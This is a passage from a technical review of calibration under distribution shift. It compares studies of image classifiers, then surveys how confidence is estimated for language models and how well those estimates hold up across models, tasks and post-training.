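*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether architectures that are well calibrated on one dataset stay well calibrated when retrained on another. The study used 39,234 convolutional architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images, for a total of 117,702 trained networks.

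The architectures come from a public collection made for automated network design. Part of it varies the connections inside a repeated block, which has six connections and five possible operations for each. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. The rest keeps one block and chooses among eight widths at each of five positions, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 designs.

Tao and colleagues ranked the 6,466 block designs by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had little in common, although the two datasets contain similar small photographs. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were uncorrelated across all designs and negatively correlated among the 1,000 most accurate. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet agreed more closely. For eleven vision transformers, there was also little correlation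 between ECE on the reduced ImageNet and on either CIFAR dataset.

Making a network wider changed its ECE only modestly on CIFAR-10 but raised it from about 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet. A calibration result on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated an architecture will be on a harder task. The networks were retrained each time, so these experiments do not measure how a trained network's calibration changes under shift.

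Tao and colleagues also tested whether robustness can serve as a proxy for calibration. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs on CIFAR-10, those with higher accuracy on adversarial or corrupted images had clearly lower ECE on ordinary test images. Among the 4,000 most accurate, most of these correlations disappeared, though accuracy under one kind of adversarial attack still correlated strongly with ECE. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images also failed as a proxy for calibration when the networks varied widely in accuracy.

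Ordinary accuracy followed the same pattern. Among networks above 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this did not hold across the whole collection, probably because weak networks can also be well calibrated. Since accuracy alone correlated strongly with ECE among the best designs, the robustness tests may have added no information about calibration beyond what accuracy gave. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, Tao and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy.

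Choosing an architecture for its calibration reduced ECE only slightly on CIFAR-10. A search that maximised accuracy alone found networks with 94.01% accuracy and an ECE of 4.25%. The same search with three times as much weight on calibration as on accuracy reached 93.57% accuracy and an ECE of 3.91%.

The ECE ranking before temperature scaling was also almost unrelated to the ranking afterwards, as expected if raw ECE mostly reflects the starting gap. But some of the disagreement is measurement error. The errors that remain after scaling are small, and Tao and colleagues found that ECE doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500.

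### Clean accuracy and calibration on satellite images

People choosing a model for satellite images can usually judge it only by its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduced such models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

Clean accuracy would have been little help in predicting the calibration of their 16 encoders under shift. Under artificial cloud of middle severity, the rankings by clean accuracy and by ECE had a τ of 0.27, so about 76 of 120 pairs were in the expected order. The ranking by clean ECE was even less informative. Two unrelated rankings of 16 encoders would give a τ outside ±0.36 about one time in 20, so neither predictor was clearly better than chance.

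This differs from what Minderer and colleagues found, although these encoders also came from many families. The encoders' ECEs on clean images may have been too similar to rank reliably. But the group averages were also misleading, because the satellite-trained encoders had a slightly lower average ECE on clean images and a higher one under corruption.

Accuracy and calibration got worse together across corruptions. At the middle severity, motion blur harmed both the least and sensor noise harmed both the most. Minderer and colleagues also found that accuracy and calibration are correlated under shift. A large drop in accuracy is therefore a good warning that confidence has become unreliable, but detecting the drop requires labelled data from the shift.

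### Calibration in several domains at once

A stricter test of ID calibration may predict more about calibration under shift. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model is less likely to rely on spurious features if it is calibrated in each of several domains separately.

Two hypothetical chest X-ray classifiers are trained on equal numbers of images from two hospitals. One relies on marks that technicians leave on the image, and the other relies on signs of the disease.

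| Classifier relies on | Confidence | Accuracy, hospital 1 | Accuracy, hospital 2 | Accuracy, both together | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technicians' marks | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Signs of disease | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the pooled data, both classifiers are perfectly calibrated and the one that relies on marks is more accurate. Checking each hospital separately reveals that its confidence is wrong in both, because the marks mean different things in different places. The formal requirement is that for every score α and every training domain e,

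E[Y | f(X) = α, domain = e] = α

Here f(X) is the predicted probability and Y is the label, 0 or 1. If this holds, a given score corresponds to the same probability that Y = 1 in every training domain. Wald and colleagues call such a classifier invariant. Conversely, they prove that the scores of any invariant classifier can be adjusted to make it calibrated in all training domains without increasing its squared error.

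Extending the property to new domains requires assuming that there are no hidden variables and that the domain does not affect the label directly. Under these assumptions, Wald and colleagues prove the extension for linear models with normally distributed features and unlimited data. If d features are spurious, a linear classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied domains must give all of them zero weight, and it will then be calibrated in every possible domain. With ten spurious features, that takes at least 21 hospitals. If the marks had the same meaning in every training hospital, calibration across those hospitals could not show that they were spurious.

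Because a calibrated model can still be useless, Wald and colleagues combine calibration with accuracy. They trained 300 models on Coloured MNIST and found a correlation of −0.92 between average ECE over the training domains and accuracy in the test domain. The penalty used in practice for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had a correlation of only −0.59 with test-domain accuracy. Coloured MNIST suits the theory unusually well because it has a built-in spurious feature.

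They also tried three adjustments on WILDS datasets. Pooled recalibration fits one isotonic regression to all the validation data. Worst-domain recalibration minimises the error in the domain where it is largest. The third method fine-tunes the top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks that started from ordinary training.

| Dataset | Original | Pooled recalibration | Worst-domain recalibration | Calibration penalty |
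|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FMoW, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The evidence for the theory is strongest on FMoW, where pooled recalibration barely helped and the methods that account for each domain helped a lot. On the other two datasets, pooled recalibration produced much of the gain. With two classes, recalibration can change a prediction by moving its score across 0.5, so a better threshold may explain part of the improvement. The original Camelyon17 results also had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four training runs. All these figures measure accuracy, so they do not directly test whether calibration carries over to new domains.

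Wenzel and colleagues tested the idea on more tasks by measuring each network's ECE on shifted datasets other than the one where they wanted to predict accuracy. Networks with a lower ECE on those datasets were more accurate under the remaining shift on OfficeHome, but less accurate on DomainNet. This is good evidence against using calibration in several domains as a general rule for finding accurate models. It does not refute the theorem, which concerns linear models that are perfectly calibrated in many training domains, because they fine-tuned each network on one dataset and compared imperfect degrees of calibration.

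Their result on FMoW is compatible with the improvement Wald and colleagues report there, because the negative correlation was for calibration on a single ID test set. Like the pooled column in the X-ray example, calibration on a single set cannot show whether the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different places.

Later theory relies on similar conditions. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) considers predictors that are calibrated with respect to a family of functions of the input and label. It proves that such a predictor is invariant across domains if some set of features has the same joint distribution with the label in every domain. Labelled data from several domains may also be hard to obtain. Roschewitz and colleagues call this requirement highly impractical when discussing another method that learns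 a temperature for each domain.

### Methods that improve robustness

Making a model more robust can improve its calibration under shift while worsening its ID calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found this when they trained ensembles with mixup, although each method tends to improve calibration when used alone.

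The table shows their results for deep ensembles of four wide ResNets. Each cell gives the percentage on clean images, then on corrupted ones. CAMixup, their proposed correction, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident.

| Training recipe | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard augmentation | 96.66 → 76.8 | 0.78 → 9.8 | 82.70 → 54.1 | 2.10 → 13.8 |
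| Mixup | 97.11 → 83.3 | 6.15 → 8.0 | 83.90 → 61.0 | 9.42 → 8.9 |
| CAMixup | 96.95 → 83.0 | 1.92 → 4.4 | 83.68 → 59.2 | 5.22 → 8.6 |
| AugMix | 97.39 → 89.5 | 0.59 → 3.3 | 84.15 → 68.2 | 5.13 → 6.7 |
| AugMix and mixup | 97.56 → 90.0 | 2.71 → 4.3 | 84.85 → 69.3 | 6.86 → 7.6 |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 97.48 → 89.9 | 1.89 → 4.7 | 84.64 → 69.2 | 5.29 → 5.9 |

On both datasets, all five additions to standard augmentation raised accuracy and lowered ECE on corrupted images. On clean images, ECE rose in every case except AugMix on CIFAR-10. Mixup alone raised clean-image ECE on CIFAR-10 to almost eight times its value with standard augmentation.

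Wen and colleagues attribute the harm to underconfidence, because mixup and averaging both lower confidence. They found the same effect with strong label smoothing. The lower confidence helps on corrupted images.

They conclude that AugMix avoids the problem because it leaves the labels unchanged. Their results support this on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 AugMix raised the deep ensemble's clean ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%. BatchEnsemble's rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%. CAMixup also worked better with BatchEnsemble. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's ECE was 1.8% without mixup, 6.4% with mixup and 1.2% with CAMixup.

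The six recipes in the table form 15 pairs on each dataset, which allows a small test of the predictors. The recipe with the lower clean ECE also had the lower ECE on corrupted images in eight pairs on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100, about what chance would give. The recipe with the higher clean accuracy had the lower corrupted ECE in 11 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. For these recipes on one architecture, clean accuracy therefore predicted calibration under corruption better than clean calibration did.

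Other ways of combining ensembles with augmentation avoid the trade-off. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each ensemble member with a different augmentation and randomly includes some unaltered images. This improved accuracy and calibration on ID and shifted data.

Gains on corrupted images may not extend to natural shifts, as the earlier results for AugMix on WILDS showed. The evidence that pretraining helps under natural shifts is stronger. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it improved calibration on both ID and shifted data, whereas calibration methods often improved one but worsened the other. As with the model families in the invented example, ID calibration was useful for choosing between pretraining and training from scratch, but could be misleading for choosing which calibration method to apply afterwards.

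## Whether the same holds for language models

For language models too, the best uncertainty method changes with the model and the task, and the method that ranks answers best is often not the best calibrated. Evidence about distribution shift is more limited, because most studies test a method on several kinds of question without fitting it on one kind and testing it on another. The studies that do test this way mostly measure ranking rather than calibration.

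### How to get confidence from a language model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the sequence probability. It shrinks as answers get longer, so many studies use the geometric mean instead:

conf(y) = exp( (1/n) · Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}) )

Here x is the question and y_1 … y_n are the tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.43 and the geometric mean is 0.76. In a long answer, most tokens only affect the wording, so the mean can be high even when the answer is wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one can use only the probability of the chosen option's letter.

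Researchers can also ask a model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, or have a second model judge it from hedging words such as "probably". Neither method requires access to the model's probabilities, but the stated numbers are often far too high. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and it was right 65.1% of the time.

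Agreement methods ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, however worded, and computes

SE = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.61, and if all ten mean Paris, it is zero. These methods multiply the computation and miss any error that the model repeats every time.

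Probes are small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They require labelled examples, so they can fail on unfamiliar data in the same way as an image classifier.

Entropy is not a probability, so computing ECE requires converting it to a scale from 0 to 1. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescale several scores using the lowest and highest values in the test set after removing extremes. An answer's confidence then depends on which other questions are in the test, and ECE partly measures the effect of the conversion.

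### Deciding which answers are correct

When questions are open-ended, a person or an automated judge must also decide whether each answer is right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 61 of them (91%) used an automated judge. Only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human judgments.

Some judges are language models, and others compare words. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of the answer and of a reference answer consists of the same words in the same order. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the combined score is

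F1 = 2 · (1/6) · 1 / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29

Several of the papers listed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) require a score of 0.5, so they would count this answer as wrong. The answer's length also lowers its sequence probability. If a judge tends to reject long answers and an uncertainty method gives them low confidence, the method's AUROC rises even if it can't detect real errors.

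*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that word-matching judges and language-model judges disagree substantially. Choosing the judge that most favours a method could move that method up the ranking. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but are less like ordinary use.

### Eighty models on one set of questions

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. They used a single prompt to request a short analysis, an option letter, a confidence from 0 to 100 and hedging words where appropriate, so each response supplied all three measures they compared. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedging after the confidence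 number was removed from the response.

The table averages the results for 66 models that have scores for all three methods.

| Source of confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities (geometric mean) | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Stated number | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Hedging words | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Hedging words did best on both measures, but their ECE of 0.25 is still poor. Token probabilities had a lower ECE for 22 of the 66 models, including GPT-4.1 (0.074 against 0.166).

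Part of the AUROC advantage comes from the judge. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the requested format and the judge gave those responses low confidence. Many of them were also wrong, so the low scores raised AUROC. The judge also saw the question, so its scores may have reflected its own assessment of the answer, although the prompt told it to consider only the confidence expressed. A check of the judge could not detect this influence because it used statements that nobody could verify, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car.

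Models ranked similarly by ECE whether they expressed confidence in hedging words or stated numbers, but their AUROC rankings agreed less. ECE and AUROC rankings were only weakly related, and for hedging words Tao and colleagues report a rank correlation close to zero. The smallest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode had the highest AUROC of the 66 models (0.793) but an ECE of 0.389. Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of 0.064 but the lowest AUROC (0.601).

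Accuracy explains much of the variation in ECE. When ECE was calculated from hedging words, all of the 66 models with accuracy above 80% had an ECE of 0.135 or less, and all those below 50% had at least 0.298. Models of similar accuracy can still differ in ECE, as with GPT-4.1 (79% accuracy, ECE 0.166) and Grok 3 (77% accuracy, ECE 0.097).

Larger models were generally better calibrated, unlike the image classifiers Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. The results for Qwen3 without reasoning suggest why. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin.

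| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE of stated number | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.898 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.898 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error hardly changes from model to model. If these models are overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence is about 90% in every case, and the larger ones are better calibrated only because they are right more often.

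Estimating confidence from agreement between samples worked better than any method that used a single response. For Qwen3-32B, comparing the answer with ten more samples gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817. The best single-response ECE was 0.149 and the best single-response AUROC was 0.705, and they came from different methods.

### Reasoning models in medicine, finance and law

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, so sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models with about 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The table shows results for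 some of the estimators, averaged over models and test datasets.

| What the estimator uses | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| A probe applied to one step at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Activations from all steps, in order | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| Activations, as a simple graph of steps | 0.653 | 0.150 | 0.216 |
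| Activations, as a graph with richer links | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| The full text (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| The full text and its division into steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |

A different estimator is best in each column. The results show only a weak trade-off between discrimination and calibration, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that it is persistent. ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is 0.002 below the best, a gap much smaller than the variation between language models. Of the 45 pairs of methods in the main results, 36 are in the same order on both measures. Even the best AUROC is low, which is a larger problem than the trade-off.

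Calibration also varied by dataset. For nearly all the methods, accuracy hardly rose with confidence on the medical questions of MedMCQA. It followed confidence more closely on MMLU-Pro and another general test.

### Clinical images and other comparisons

The difference between the two measures is much clearer in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 12 vision-language models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, with 210 questions for each of eight image types, such as MRI scans and microscope images. Of eight uncertainty methods, the probability of the option letter had the best AUROC, or statistically tied for it, on 11 of the 12 models. No single method led on ECE. For four of the models, the table compares the letter's probability with the method that had the lowest ECE. Values are percentages.

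| Model | Letter: AUROC | Letter: ECE | Method with lowest ECE | Its AUROC | Its ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.0 | 20.5 | Entropy from sampled answers' probabilities | 66.6 | 19.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 67.0 | 21.2 | Entropy from sampled answers' probabilities | 62.4 | 18.6 |
| Molmo-72B | 59.8 | 34.6 | Spread of sampled answers in a vector space | 55.0 | 10.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 55.1 | 53.1 | Average token probability | 54.2 | 18.7 |

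The probability of the answer letter usually ranked answers better than the average over all tokens did. The 80-model study used such an average, so its poor results for token probabilities may not apply to the probability of the answer itself.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's uncertainty estimates were least useful where it was least accurate. It answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty estimates were best on those questions. On microscope images of tissue, it answered 32% correctly, ECE was around 40%, and no method separated right from wrong answers well. This pattern did not hold for every model, and accuracy was linked more consistently with AUROC than with ECE.

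Testoni and Calixto (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) found that semantic entropy performed best overall across ten open models on clinical questions without images. They did not test the probability of the answer letter in that comparison, so the two results need not conflict. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest AUROC with semantic entropy but was among the worst calibrated.

Smaller comparisons also find that the best method varies. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested four methods on four sets of questions, and on three of the sets the method with the lowest ECE was not the one with the highest AUROC. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming. The results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, but two methods based on agreement between answers did best overall.

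### The effect of post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4. One proposed reason is that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

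Evidence from Llama 2 supports the same conclusion. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

The results for Qwen3 in the 80-model study are newer and more mixed. Tao and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions that answered either after a short analysis or in an extended reasoning mode.

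| Qwen3 model | Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated number | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | Base | 0.556 | 0.310 | 0.359 | 0.565 |
| 8B | Post-trained | 0.587 | 0.363 | 0.320 | 0.572 |
| 8B | Reasoning mode | 0.840 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.785 |
| 14B | Base | 0.593 | 0.270 | 0.335 | 0.595 |
| 14B | Post-trained | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.700 |
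| 14B | Reasoning mode | 0.829 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.809 |
| 30B | Base | 0.604 | 0.253 | 0.324 | 0.558 |
| 30B | Post-trained | 0.662 | 0.269 | 0.264 | 0.733 |
| 30B | Reasoning mode | 0.861 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.791 |

In Tao and colleagues' full results, whether post-training harms calibration depends on how confidence is measured. Without extended reasoning, post-training raised the ECE of token probabilities in all six pairs of models, from 0.6B to 30B, but lowered the ECE of the confidence that models stated as a number in all six. It also raised the AUROC of token probabilities in five pairs. Tao and colleagues conclude that post-training improves both ECE and AUROC for all three methods, but the ECE results for token probabilities do not support this.

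Reasoning mode greatly lowered ECE, but again mostly by raising accuracy. For the 8B model, accuracy rose by 25.3 points and the ECE of its stated confidence fell by 24.7, as would happen if the model stated the same confidence but was right more often. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of excluding responses. Tao and colleagues excluded an average of 17% because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. Reasoning models often ran out of space before answering, and if this happened more on hard questions, excluding those responses made the models look more accurate and better calibrated.

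Reasoning does not always make stated confidence reliable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also included the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models in their benchmark, where the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.279.

Further fine-tuning can harm calibration too. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on science questions, was best calibrated early in training, as their image classifiers were.

Qwen3 dates from 2025, and none of these studies compares the leading models of late 2026 before and after post-training. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on clinical images was above 39% with every method. Fazla and colleagues suspect that post-training made the model overconfident, but they had no base version to compare it with.

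### Fitting a method on one dataset and testing it on another

In the following studies, distribution shift means a difference between the data used to fit an uncertainty method and the data used to test it. Shift from a language model's own training data is harder to identify, because outsiders rarely know what that data contained. Worse calibration on law than on mathematics does not necessarily indicate such a shift, since the law questions may just be harder for the model.

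Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes on data progressively less like the test data. They measured ranking with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which compares how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the most uncertain:

PRR = (AUC_method − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

The table gives the PRR of a probe on the middle-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

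| Data used to train the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from another task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from another task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe scored higher than this on familiar data but lower under every shift. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance (−0.01).

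Choices that matter little on familiar data can matter a lot under shift. On familiar short answers, a probe on the last layer scored 0.54, not far below the 0.63 of a probe on the middle layer. When trained on several datasets from another task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. Stacey and colleagues also combined the middle-layer probe with sequence probability, relying more on sequence probability for unfamiliar inputs. On short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 under the largest shift.

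The choice of judge affected these results too. For long answers from the same dataset, a probe had a PRR of 0.39 when AlignScore, an automated score, was used to judge both the training and test answers. When a language model judged the training answers instead, the PRR fell to −0.08.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *From Signals to Transfer*, where they tested 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. Raw activations and attention patterns did best on familiar data but lost much of their lead on other datasets. More complex probes helped little with the strongest inputs and generally transferred worse.

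Fewer studies report calibration under shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with uncertain weights, compares its method with a Laplace approximation added after training. It reports that the Laplace approximation had the lower ECE on the science questions used for fine-tuning and on similar ones. On more distant subjects, the new method had the lowest ECE for computer science (11.1%), law (16.5%) and health (12.9%), but did much worse than Laplace on engineering (20.4% against 12.8%).

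*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a calibrator using agreement between a model's answers, without the correct answers. When the test questions were in different languages from the fitting data, its best version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. Another version was well calibrated on familiar data but worse calibrated than raw probabilities when fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

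Training a model to state better confidence can affect ECE and AUROC differently under shift. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a confidence before and after reasoning. On the unfamiliar factual questions of SimpleQA, it had a better (higher) AUROC than a competing method but a worse (higher) ECE.

Fazla and colleagues created a more controlled shift by replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points. ECE rose for all 96 combinations of model and method, by up to 38.7 points, because uncertainty hardly increased. Uncertainty on the original question somewhat predicted which correct answers would become wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the answer letter predicted this with an AUROC of 0.648.

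### Which findings from image classifiers recur

The probe results closely match those of Lawal and colleagues, who tuned methods for engineering data and found that gains on validation data did not predict gains under hard shift. The replaced-option test also shows the main pattern found in image classifiers, where shift lowers accuracy more than confidence.

The effects of architecture and training are as hard to separate in language models as in image classifiers. Tao and colleagues compared two similar Qwen3 models, one that uses all its parameters for every token and a mixture of experts that uses only a tenth of them. They report that the mixture of experts gave better uncertainty estimates when these were based on hedging words. Their full results show that its AUROC was higher with and without reasoning, but its ECE was worse without reasoning (0.243 against 0.218). When the estimates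 were based on token probabilities, its ECE was worse in both modes. Even if all these results agreed, one pair of models would not be enough to establish the effect of architecture.

These studies did not test how the starting gap affects calibration under shift. It could matter, because language models' confidence scores can be too low or too high. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' results, confidence from sequence probability averaged 58.7% on yes-or-no questions, which the model answered with 79.0% accuracy, and 65.2% on trivia questions, which it answered with 61.0% accuracy. A correction that raised confidence on the yes-or-no questions would worsen the overconfidence on trivia if it were also applied there, just as a temperature fitted on clean images can worsen calibration under shift.

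None of these studies ranks many language models by ECE on one dataset and then checks whether the ranking holds under increasingly severe shift, as Minderer and colleagues did for image classifiers. The 80-model study includes enough models but uses only one set of questions, and the probe studies test only a few models at several levels of shift.
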